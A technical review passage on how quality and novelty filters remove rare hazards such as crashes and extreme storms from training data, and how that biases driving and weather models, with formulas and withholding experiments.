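Almost nobody has measured how much more often a filter rejects one kind of event than another. One exception is *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026), a study from Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among people on solar construction sites. The study examined a pipeline that finds people in images and estimates the positions of their joints. The pipeline discards anyone whose detection confidence is below 0.5 or whose joints have an average uncertainty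 above 150 millimetres. Workers who were kneeling, squatting or bent double made up only 84 of the 3,762 people it kept, about 2%.

Agarwal and colleagues first sorted the rejected people by their estimated poses, and many appeared to be kneeling or bending. This method was unreliable because the uncertain joints that caused a rejection also determined the pose label. When the researchers added similar noise to poses they trusted, about as many turned into apparent kneeling or bending. They then tried four other clues, including the shape of the box around each person and an image classifier that ignored the joints. By these measures, low poses passed the filter at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of other poses. If the true ratio is 0.5, low poses would have made up a little over 4% of the people before filtering, ignoring a later step that removed near-duplicates.

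All four clues support the same conclusion, but nobody has checked the rejected images by hand, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The limit on uncertainty in the joint positions seems to cause most of it. Many of the rejected workers may still have had a usable bounding box, which is all a person detector needs for training, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping valid boxes even when the pose estimate fails.

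In a test on 968 simulated workers, a separate person detector's detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower when the figures were in poses from the site data than when the same figures were standing. People near the ground may therefore be both harder to detect and more likely to disappear from the training data.

The table matches each level to the filter that seems most likely to remove it. Apart from the last row, the matches follow from the definitions, and no study has measured them.

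| Level | Driving example | Filter most likely to remove it | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Low sun blinds the camera | Image-quality check | Overexposure lowers the quality score | Reasoning |
| Domain | Traffic drives on the left | Novelty score | The whole setting differs from most of the data | Reasoning |
| Object | Bear in a residential street | Novelty score | Few or no similar objects in the data | Reasoning |
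| Scene | Car parked on the pavement | Map-consistency rule | The map shows no road at that position | Reasoning |
| Scenario, before impact | Person steps out from behind a trailer | Human or model review | Looks like an object appearing from nowhere | Reasoning |
| Scenario, at impact | Car hits the person | Motion limit | Acceleration far above that of normal driving | Reasoning |
| Method layer | Kneeling person whose pose the software cannot estimate | Model-confidence check | The filter rejects cases where the model is unsure | Measured on construction sites by Agarwal and colleagues, with unverified pose labels |

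Guo and colleagues found almost no near misses by the human driver in NAVSIM. This is the nearest thing to a measurement at the scenario level, but NAVSIM filters on a driving score rather than on motion limits or review.

A table also makes the matches look more exact than they are. Heavy snow could fail an image-quality check as well as a novelty score, and a tree across the road breaks a map-consistency rule only if the rule covers fixed objects.

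### When surprise is the reason for deletion

Novelty scores have a more basic problem than the other filters. Suppose a model trained on ordinary driving gives each record a probability *p*(*x*), and a filter measures surprise as

*s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*).

Rare records get high scores, so a filter that deletes every record with *s* above a threshold τ deletes every record with a probability below *e*^(−τ). Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as a record with a probability close to zero, and Bolte and colleagues define it partly by prediction error. Such a filter therefore deletes corner cases by construction. A better model of ordinary driving does not help, because it identifies departures from ordinary driving more accurately.

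The filter removes artefacts as well as real rare events because both have a very low probability. The target distribution includes real collisions but not tracking errors. Developers cannot tell the two apart using a score calculated only from the observed data, so they need another source of information, such as a second sensor, a crash database or the laws of motion.

We can tell from this argument which kinds of clips the filter targets, but not how many hazards it removes. That number depends partly on how the pipeline combines the scores, which are imperfect. If one frame in a 100-frame clip is 50 times as surprising as each of the others, the clip's average rises by only about half. A filter based on the average might therefore keep a clip of a sudden impact that a filter based on the highest value would delete.

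At least one driving dataset applies a similar rule. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) is a collection of first-person driving video with estimated paths for the recording car. Its developers removed paths for "significant deviation from typical driving patterns", which they thought annotation or sensor errors could have caused. The failed examples they show contain erratic points that don't follow the road, so the rule does catch real errors. But it could also remove an accurate path of a car skidding off the road, because that also deviates from typical driving.

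Other developers keep footage because it is unusual, as Bolte and colleagues intended. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each clip a score from 1 to 10. Routine driving gets 1 or 2, and extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision get 9 or 10. A clip counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changes the recording car's behaviour, such as by making it brake or swerve. This is a sensible test of relevance, and it should reject many glitches, because a driver doesn't brake for a tracking error. But it could also undervalue hazards the driver failed to notice, which are often the ones that end in a crash.

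This problem is also known outside driving. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) criticises methods that filter out rare but valid examples as outliers and generate extra variations of corrupted ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that when a filter wrongly flags correct examples, a minority class or group might disappear from the dataset.

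### Physical limits and ordinary-looking danger

A filter based on physical impossibility need not affect corner cases. Islam and Das discarded jumps of more than five metres between frames, which is equivalent to a limit of about 150 metres per second, or 540 km/h. They describe this as a check for gross location errors, not a speed limit. No pedestrian or car at an intersection moves that fast, even in a crash, so the rule removes errors without removing hazards. Their much lower limit on walking speed is based on normal behaviour, so it may remove hazards too.

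*CoVLA* (2024), a driving dataset recorded at 20 frames per second, drops any path in which the car moves more than 1.59 metres between frames. The limit is based on a top speed of 100 km/h, or 1.38 metres per frame, plus a 15% margin. This is equivalent to about 114 km/h, so the rule would remove the path of a car doing 130 km/h. It would not remove a path because the car hit a wall, since a car that stops suddenly moves less between frames. Limits on speed and limits on acceleration can therefore affect crash data quite differently.

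Even a rule with a sound physical basis can reject good records. The *CoVLA* developers also looked for paths that vibrated ten times a second, which a real car cannot do. They smoothed each path and rejected it if the original differed too much from the smoothed version. On test data, 36% of the paths this check flagged were valid. The developers accepted the loss because the dataset was large. That is reasonable if the lost paths are typical, but less so if they include hard swerves, which also differ from their smoothed versions.

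Other hazards pass most filters because they look ordinary until the last second. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 20 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, but the cars collide 2.4 seconds after the front car began braking, with a speed difference of 12 metres per second. Until the collision, both cars brake within the limits of normal tyres. If they have equal mass and lock together, the impact changes each car's speed by 6 metres per second. Over a tenth of a second, that is 60 metres per second squared, far above any limit meant for ordinary driving.

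At ten frames per second, the recording has about 24 unremarkable frames of braking and then one or two that look impossible. If the filter rejects the whole clip, the training data loses the lead-up along with the crash. If the filter cuts only the frames that look impossible, the training data still shows a car following too closely but not the crash, which adds to survivorship bias.

### Frequency and failure

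The taxonomies do not show how often each kind of event occurs. Breitenstein and colleagues order their levels by difficulty of detection, with examples ranging from a traffic jam, which many drivers encounter every day, to a bear, which most will never encounter. A dataset could include every level and still lack the few situations that cause most deaths. In 2021, Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues listed the coverage of corner cases in training data as an open research question. The levels are still in use; *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, cites them to describe the range of corner cases.

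A taxonomy also cannot show whether a model trained without an event will fail to predict it. Under the definition by Schmidt and colleagues, a bear is a corner case for any model whose training data contain no bears. Yet a model trained on examples of cars stopping for dogs, deer and cattle might predict fairly well that a car will stop for a bear. A model trained on thousands of emergency stops but no impacts may have more difficulty predicting a crash, because the motion after contact follows a different pattern from anything in its data.

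## How deleting data changes what a model predicts

A generative model learns to produce each kind of record about as often as it appears in the training data. If a filter removes a larger share of crashes than of ordinary driving, the model will tend to generate too few crashes. Probability theory gives the size of this shortfall for an ideal model, one that matches its training frequencies exactly. No real network does that, but the ideal case shows which filters distort a model's predictions and which only shrink the dataset.

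### The filtered distribution

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of drawing record *x* from the raw data, and *a*(*x*) the chance that the filter keeps it. For a whole group of records, such as all crashes, *a* is the share that survives. The probability of drawing *x* and keeping it is *p*(*x*) × *a*(*x*). Added up over all records, these products give *Z*, the share of the raw data that the filter keeps. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities of the remaining records add up to 1 again:

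*p*_f(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *a*(*x*) / *Z*.

Here *p*_f is the filtered distribution, from which the model learns. A group becomes rarer only if its survival rate is below *Z*, the survival rate for all the data. NVIDIA's stricter Cosmos pipeline kept about 4% of its clips, so *Z* was about 0.04. If 4% of the crash clips also survived, crashes made up the same share of the data after filtering as before. We therefore can't tell from the total share of deleted clips alone whether hazards became rarer.

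Suppose a developer has 10 million driving clips, of which 100 show hazards and 50,000 contain artefacts. Suppose too that the filter removes 95% of the clips with artefacts and 0.1% of the ordinary clips, but 80% of the clips that show hazards.

| Kind of clip | Before | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,949,900 | 9,950 | 9,939,950 |
| Artefact | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| Hazard | 100 | 80 | 20 |
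| All | 10,000,000 | 57,530 | 9,942,470 |

The share of hazards falls from one clip in 100,000 to about one in 497,000. The developer could easily miss this. Only 80 of the 57,530 rejected clips (0.14%) are hazards, so a reviewer who watches 500 random rejects has about an even chance of finding none. The reviewer would have to watch about 2,150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anyone who receives only the finished dataset has no rejects to check. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl warned in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (2014) that bias from excluding records "can rarely be detected".

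A cheaper test would be to run 100 recordings of known crashes through the filter and count how many it keeps. If it keeps 20, the true share of such recordings it keeps is probably between 13% and 29%. But crash recordings often come from dashcams, whose picture quality differs from that of the developer's own cameras, so the filter might treat the developer's own crash clips differently.

The filter also helps by reducing the number of artefacts per hazard from 500 to 125. Any filter that removes artefacts at a higher rate than hazards improves this ratio. The filtered clips contain fewer crashes, but less of what a model learns from them about sudden motion comes from tracking errors. That could be a good trade for a developer who wants to generate a realistic crash on request, but it is a worse one for a developer who wants to know how often crashes happen.

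### Filtering on context and filtering on outcome

Let *c* be the context that a world model receives (recent observations and any proposed action) and *y* the outcome it predicts. A record is now a pair (*c*, *y*), and its probability after filtering is

*p*_f(*c*, *y*) = *p*(*c*) *p*(*y* | *c*) *a*(*c*, *y*) / *Z*.

To get the probability of *y* in a given context, divide by the total for all possible outcomes *y*′ in that context. Both *p*(*c*) and *Z* cancel, which leaves

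*p*_f(*y* | *c*) = *p*(*y* | *c*) *a*(*c*, *y*) / Σ *p*(*y*′ | *c*) *a*(*c*, *y*′),

where the sum runs over every *y*′. So *p*_f(*y* | *c*) is proportional to *p*(*y* | *c*) *a*(*c*, *y*). If the filter looks only at the context, *a* is the same for every outcome and cancels as well.

A dataset contains 1,000 similar traffic conflicts, of which 100 end in a collision. One filter deletes 80% of the clips because rain on the lens blurs the opening frames, regardless of how the conflict ends. About 200 conflicts remain, 20 of them with collisions, so the collision chance is still 10%. Another filter keeps all 900 safe endings but deletes 80 of the 100 collisions because the motion at impact looks impossible. This leaves 920 conflicts, 20 of them with collisions, and the collision chance the model learns falls to about 2%. The model has the same number of collisions to learn from in both cases,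 but the second filter distorts the learned chance because it deletes clips based on their outcome.

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives the general theorem. The selected data alone are enough to recover the probability of an outcome given its context if and only if selection is independent of the outcome once the context is fixed. The "if" half is the cancellation above. The "only if" half means that no analysis of the 920 remaining conflicts can restore the 10% without further assumptions or outside data.

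Whether an event is part of the context or the outcome depends on when the prediction starts. Suppose a filter deletes clips in which a van suddenly appears from behind a lorry, because this looks like a tracking error. If a prediction starts with the van already in view, the van is part of the context and the deletion does little harm. If the prediction starts ten seconds earlier, the van's appearance is part of the outcome, and the model will generate it too rarely. A collision test that starts half a second before impact could miss this problem, but counting hazards over long rollouts should reveal it.

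An outcome filter does the most harm when the ending is uncertain. It multiplies the odds of a collision by the ratio of the two survival rates, which is 0.2 in the example. A true collision chance of 10% becomes 2%, and one of 50% becomes 17%, but one of 99% only falls to 95%. If the context makes a collision certain, the filter changes nothing as long as some of those clips survive. Developers therefore have a reason to supply several frames instead of one, so that the model can infer how fast the other car is approaching and is less uncertain about the ending.

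### When reweighting can undo the damage

If developers know *a*(*x*), they can give each surviving record a weight of 1/*a*(*x*) in training. The weight cancels the *a*(*x*) in the formula and restores the original proportions. In the conflict example, each of the 20 surviving collisions counts five times, which makes 100 collisions against 900 safe endings and restores the original collision rate of 10%.

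This works only if *a* is never zero for anything the model needs to learn. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) assumes this in its formal model of sample selection, where every object has a positive chance of selection that may depend on both its features and its class. A filter with a fixed speed limit breaks this assumption because it deletes every record of a pedestrian thrown faster than the limit.

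An average survival rate can hide the complete loss of one type of event. Suppose 50 of the 100 collisions are rear-end shunts and 50 are cars hitting pedestrians, and the filter keeps 20 shunts and no pedestrian collisions. The average survival rate is 20%, so a developer might give every surviving collision a weight of five. The collision chance returns to 10%, but every collision the model has seen is a shunt. Even if both types survived, counting 20 collisions five times each would add no new detail about how collisions unfold.

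OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a large-scale use of reweighting, along with filters that removed violent and sexual pictures from an image generator's training data. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, so "woman" became about 9% rarer relative to "man". Yet when OpenAI compared versions of an earlier model trained with and without the filters, the filtered version responded to "a ceo" almost exclusively with images of men. Either the filters had a much stronger effect in that context than overall, or the model exaggerated the change in its data.

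To correct the proportions, OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether an image came from the raw or the filtered collection. If the classifier gave an 80% chance that an image came from the raw collection, the image got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. This ratio estimates *p*(*x*)/*p*_f(*x*), which equals *Z*/*a*(*x*), so OpenAI did not have to know *a* in advance. Weighting the images reduced the changes for both words to about 1%.

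The method would be harder to apply to driving hazards. OpenAI still had the raw images, and it deliberately used a crude classifier that would capture broad categories instead of relearning the filter. Women appear in a large share of pictures, but a crude classifier might miss 100 crashes in 10 million clips and give them about the same weight as other traffic. OpenAI also found a simpler remedy in deleting less data. The original filters had removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective filters gave the next model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women.

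Developers who no longer have the raw data can compare the filtered collection with a small sample known to be representative, and estimate the ratio between how common each kind of example is in the two. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) used this approach for image generators in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*. They point out that estimates of the ratio get worse when the two distributions are far apart or the samples are small. Adding noise to the images brings the distributions closer together, so they estimated a separate ratio at each noise level. In a test with two artificial clusters, the total estimation error was 39% of the error with the ratio from clean data. But the representative sample has to contain the missing events, and a small random sample will rarely include any hazards.

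Reweighting also brings back the artefacts. In the example with 10 million clips, the filter kept one artefact in 20, so full weights would make the remaining 2,500 count as 50,000 again. The developer wants to give a real crash a weight of five and a tracking error that looks like a crash a weight of zero, but that requires telling them apart, which the filter failed to do.

### Learning from what remains

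A real network can do better than the formula because it does not treat each kind of event separately. It may learn how a car moves under hard braking from thousands of harmless stops and apply that knowledge to the few stops that end in a crash.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) show this kind of generalisation in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained generators on artificial strings of symbols built by layered rules, much as a grammar builds sentences from phrases. The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings, and each model trained on 20,000 of them. The models produced valid strings that were not in the training data, so they had learned the rules and could combine known parts in new ways.

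By analogy, a driving model might combine a wet road with a van pulling out, even if it had never seen the two together. It is less clear whether the model could predict something entirely missing from its data, such as the motion after an impact. A filter that removes most crashes but leaves a few varied ones may therefore harm the model's predictions much less than one that removes them all.

The same experiment also shows how training can make rare events rarer in a model's output. As a model began to copy its training strings, it first overproduced the most common patterns and underproduced rare ones. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar drift towards common features in a model trained on 10,000 photographs of faces, and this phase lasted longer in a smaller model. A developer can avoid the phase by stopping training when the error on unseen data starts to rise, but the margin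 is narrow, and a developer who saves the model only occasionally may miss it.

### Heavy tails

Many video and weather models are diffusion models, which start from random noise, usually Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and remove it step by step until an image or forecast remains. Several theoretical results concern how well this process can reproduce heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

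Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, proved a limit for diffusion models and other generators that start from Gaussian noise. If *X* is one of the generated quantities and μ is its average, then

P(|*X* − μ| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−*t*²/*C*²),

where *C* depends largely on how strongly the network amplifies changes in the noise. At *t* = 3*C*, the limit is about one in 4,000. At 6*C*, it is less than one in a quadrillion. In a typical heavy-tailed distribution, by contrast, doubling the threshold might only cut the probability to a quarter. More training data or a larger network does not remove the limit. When Tam and Dunson trained generators on 10,000 draws from a very heavy-tailed distribution, the output matched the centre of the data well but contained no outliers.

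This theorem is less relevant to road safety than to finance because vehicle speeds, unlike financial losses, have physical upper bounds. *C* can also be large, in which case the limit affects only values far beyond anything a developer would test.

One proposed remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaced Gaussian noise with noise from a Student-t distribution, which produces more extreme values. On high-resolution American weather data, the resulting model captured extremes much better than a standard diffusion model.

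But Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, question whether such models learn their extremes from the data. They repeated the test on artificial data after setting all the network's parameters to zero. The Student-t model's tails hardly changed, so they came mostly from the noise and the sampling procedure. Training clearly improved the tails on wildfire sizes, where each record is a single number. This suggests that the shortage of extreme examples is part of the difficulty in larger problems.

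Cherkaoui and colleagues also trained five models on small photographs, with ten times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. The best model, which used ordinary Gaussian noise, produced rare classes at 56% of the correct rate, and the Student-t model produced them at 6%. These figures count only images that passed a quality check, so some of the shortfall may be rare images that came out badly. Each final model was also trained only once. Even the best model underproduced the rare classes, although they were only moderately rare and nobody had filtered them out. Cherkaoui and colleagues conclude that better training "cannot compensate for the absence of representative tail observations".

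### Separate outcomes

Collisions pose a different problem from heavy tails. A car either hits a pedestrian or misses, so the possible futures form separate groups with little in between. A generator maps a continuous range of noise to these groups, so its output has to change very steeply between noise values that produce a hit and those that produce a miss.

Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, proved that this steepness is unavoidable, whatever the network's design. In their simplest example, two equal groups of outcomes lie around −*a* and *a*, each with spread σ. For the standard order-preserving mapping from noise to outcome, the slope at the midpoint is

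σ exp(*a*²/2σ²).

With *a* = 1, reducing the spread from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the slope from 3.7 to about 54,000. At that slope, tiny rounding errors in the noise can cause large changes in the outcome. Developers can limit the slope to keep the calculation stable, but the model then reproduces separate groups less accurately. In one numerical test, a generator trained on two groups missed one completely.

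A model can also miss a rare group without much effect on its overall accuracy. If a group with probability *w* is dropped and its probability is shared among the others, the total variation distance between the original and new distributions is *w*. This distance is the largest possible difference in an event's probability under the two distributions. For a hazard that occurs in one clip out of 100,000, the distance is 0.00001, which is far too small to show up in a general measure of video quality.

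Even a model that generates both collisions and safe endings may get their proportions wrong. Diffusion models learn the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Suppose collisions make up a share *w* of all futures and have their own distribution *p*₁. Among the collisions, log *p*(*x*) = log *w* + log *p*₁(*x*). Since log *w* is constant, it disappears from the gradient. The score among collisions is therefore the same whether they make up 10% or 2% of futures, and the same argument applies to safe endings. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to the relative size of separate groups.

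Diffusion models partly avoid this because they learn scores at many noise levels. With enough noise, the groups overlap, and their relative size affects the score. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) argues that the problem may persist because training averages over all noise levels, including those at which the groups remain separate. However, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues proved in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) that, for mixtures of two bell curves, a sufficiently accurate score at all noise levels guarantees nearly correct proportions.

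They also tested a model trained on handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights. With a standard noise schedule (the amount of noise at each step), the share of ones in its output had a relative error of 1%. With a schedule designed to spend less time at the informative noise levels, the error rose to 31%, although the digits looked about as good as before. A developer who speeds up a world model by changing its sampling schedule could therefore change how often it predicts collisions without a visible loss of quality. The test used two common groups, so it is weak evidence about hazards a thousand or more times rarer.

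### What theory leaves open

To use the filter formulas, developers need the value of *a* for real hazards, but they have published almost no such figures. In the conflict example, if 95% of collisions survive, the learned collision chance is 9.5% instead of 10%, which hardly matters. If none survive, the learned chance is zero. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a relative pass rate of 0.26 to 0.66 for kneeling or bending workers. If a driving filter passed collisions at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of safe endings, the model would learn a collision chance between 2.8% and 6.8% when the true chance was 10%, but nobody has shown that driving filters treat crashes similarly.

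Theory also gives little guidance on how far a particular network will generalise. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) establishes how accurately the best possible method can learn the score of heavy-tailed data from a given number of examples. Such guarantees assume a fair sample of the distribution the model should learn. After filtering, more data of the same kind brings an ideal model closer to *p*_f, which still lacks the hazards. Even when no data has been deleted, *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) lists as an open problem when a network can accurately learn to remove noise from heavy-tailed data.

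No existing theorem establishes whether a video model that has seen hard braking but no impacts can predict an impact. Weather researchers have tested the equivalent case by leaving the strongest storms out of the training data, and found that similar events recorded elsewhere can partly make up for the missing storms.

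## Experiments that withhold extreme events from training

A withholding experiment trains the same model with and without chosen events. This gives the most direct evidence of how deleting those events affects the model. If researchers repeat the training from several random starting points and the version trained without the events is consistently worse on new events of that kind, the deletion is probably the cause.

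Weather researchers have run the best experiments of this type, mainly because their data suit it. The ERA5 dataset describes the whole atmosphere on one grid over many decades, so researchers can rank storms by strength, delete those beyond a limit, and test the model on storms from after the training period. Retraining is also practical, at least for the smaller weather models. A similar experiment in driving would require finding every crash among millions of clips and then training a large video model several times.

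### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

FourCastNet is a neural network that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 record for 1979–2015. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

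They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre. Normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm. Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole planet. For one version of the data, they removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, along with the two snapshots before each one. This removed about a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three classes on the usual five-point scale.

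Deleting a quarter of the snapshots also deletes a quarter of the ordinary weather, which could harm the model for reasons unrelated to cyclones. For the control version, the same number of snapshots were therefore removed from the training data at random, with the same spread over the seasons, but every strong cyclone was kept.

| Training data | What Sun and colleagues removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
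|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random control | A quarter of snapshots, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter of snapshots with strong cyclones | Much too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | About half as many strong-cyclone snapshots | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
| None in the North Atlantic | About 9% as many | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

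Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version of the training data from different random starting points, 25 in all. Training each one took about seven days on four graphics processors. They tested the networks on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5. They defined that strength as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network made 51 forecasts of every cyclone from slightly different starting states, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per version.

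Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in September 2023, is a clear example. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the full-data networks showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late, and the control networks did about as well. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly. In their forecasts, its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm.

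The other cyclones followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed the 988 hPa limit, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the first day of strengthening fairly well. The predicted strengthening then almost stopped near the lowest pressures in their training data. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, the networks predicted that the storm would weaken, even though it was already stronger at the start than any storm in training. No forecast reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few got down to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

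The networks were blind in both senses used earlier. They didn't produce the hazard from an ordinary start, and they didn't forecast its development correctly once it was visible. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected a weaker storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

The usual average scores did not reveal the problem. All three versions had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as the full-data networks. That makes sense, since a cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

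A test of physical consistency would not have distinguished the two sets of networks either. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure roughly balances the outward effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from the full-data networks broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and that forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones were not noticeably worse. Missing examples therefore explain the weak storms better than missing physics does. The result also suggests that a model's plausibility score can be a poor guide to whether it has learned about a hazard.

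The control makes the result convincing. It kept all the strong cyclones but lost other snapshots, so the share of snapshots with a strong cyclone rose from a quarter to a third. That might have given it a slight advantage over the full-data version, yet the two performed alike. The amount of data and the exact share of strong storms therefore seem to matter much less than having any such storms in the training data.

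Sun and colleagues tested only one network design and one kind of extreme, so it is less certain how far the result extends. They expect other weather models to have the same weakness because these learn in much the same way. The gap between the training and test data was also wide. The strongest tropical storms left in training had a pressure of 988 hPa, and the test storms went below 970 hPa. A network trained on Category 4 cyclones might have been able to forecast Category 5 ones.

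### Learning from another ocean

The reduced data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. The network apparently could not transfer these extreme values to tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds rise steeply as its pressure falls. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive a midlatitude storm, which can have low pressure but light winds.

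The networks could transfer much more of what they learned between tropical cyclones in different oceans. Those trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the full-data networks. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones had similar success in that ocean. Transfer could have failed, because the inputs include geographical information from which a network could learn separate rules for each ocean.

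The transfer was incomplete. Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks did worse than the full-data ones because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of the removed snapshots, but less so for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Differences between the oceans probably matter too, so removing a small group of events can make a network somewhat worse even when most related events remain.

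### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai with more rain than the city normally gets in a year. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value there between 1979 and 2020 was 33 millimetres. Even so, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) that two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

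The models could have predicted the Dubai storm by extrapolation, from weaker events at the same place, or by translocation, from equally strong or stronger events of the same type elsewhere. It was a midlatitude storm that carried moist air over cooler air, and the training data contained many such storms with as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues call this kind of event a regional gray swan. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

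Retraining GraphCast from scratch without these storms would have cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned the finished model (trained it a little further) on altered records from 2008 to 2017. They capped rainfall at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in storms of the same type outside Dubai and left the Dubai records unchanged. They reasoned that this change should make no difference if GraphCast had relied on weaker storms in Dubai.

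The forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres. GraphCast still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates in 2024 hardly changed. Its rainfall forecasts for the tropics, where the data were unaltered, also stayed about the same. Sun and colleagues concluded that the original forecast had depended on translocation.

This is good evidence that rainfall records from elsewhere influence the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence against extrapolation. The cap trained GraphCast on false records, in which a storm with enough moisture for 80 millimetres of rain produced only 30, rather than simply hiding strong storms. GraphCast applies the same learned weights in different regions, so it could have applied the false limit to Dubai regardless of how it first learned to forecast heavy rain there. The main text also reports no control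 fine-tuned in the same way on uncapped data. Such a control would have shown whether fine-tuning itself caused general damage, though this is unlikely given how little else changed.

The cap is more like smoothing vehicle tracks, which turns hard braking into gentler braking, than like deleting clips. By analogy with GraphCast, a driving model trained on smoothed tracks might detect the danger but predict too mild an outcome. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that repairing a record is safer than removing it.

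Sun and colleagues also looked at five storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023 that were among the strongest in the Northern Hemisphere. Each brought more than 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast 30 to 60 millimetres five days ahead, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. They argue that if the model underestimates events even within the range of its training data, it is unlikely to extrapolate well beyond that range.

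Smoothing may also have contributed to these low forecasts. A third model, FuXi, forecast a peak of about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. The event was equally rare in both cases, so the difference probably comes from smoothing, which removes fine detail and becomes stronger in FuXi's longer forecasts. Sun and colleagues accept that the models may have some ability to extrapolate that smoothing hides.

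### Harvey and other withheld floods

An experiment at Duke University supports the opposite conclusion. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a diffusion model that produces hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas. A user supplies the first hours of a storm and can also set properties such as its duration and rainfall intensity. StormGen then generates all the remaining hours together. The data contain 389 storms from 2015 to 2024.

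For the withholding test, Tsao and colleagues set a boundary to separate the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from the rest. They excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and a general setting for extreme storms derived from the training data, but not the storm's actual duration or intensity.

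StormGen generated 32 continuations of each storm, and many of them fell in the region excluded from training. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak. This share varied between storms but did not fall systematically with severity.

For Harvey, StormGen received one hour of rainfall and generated 64 continuations, which lasted from 32 to 96 hours. The available record covers 71 hours. Over two river catchments north of central Houston, the median continuation produced 268 millimetres of rain in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. StormGen therefore predicted extreme rain but overestimated the amount by about 60%, consistent with its general tendency to make storms too long and too wet.

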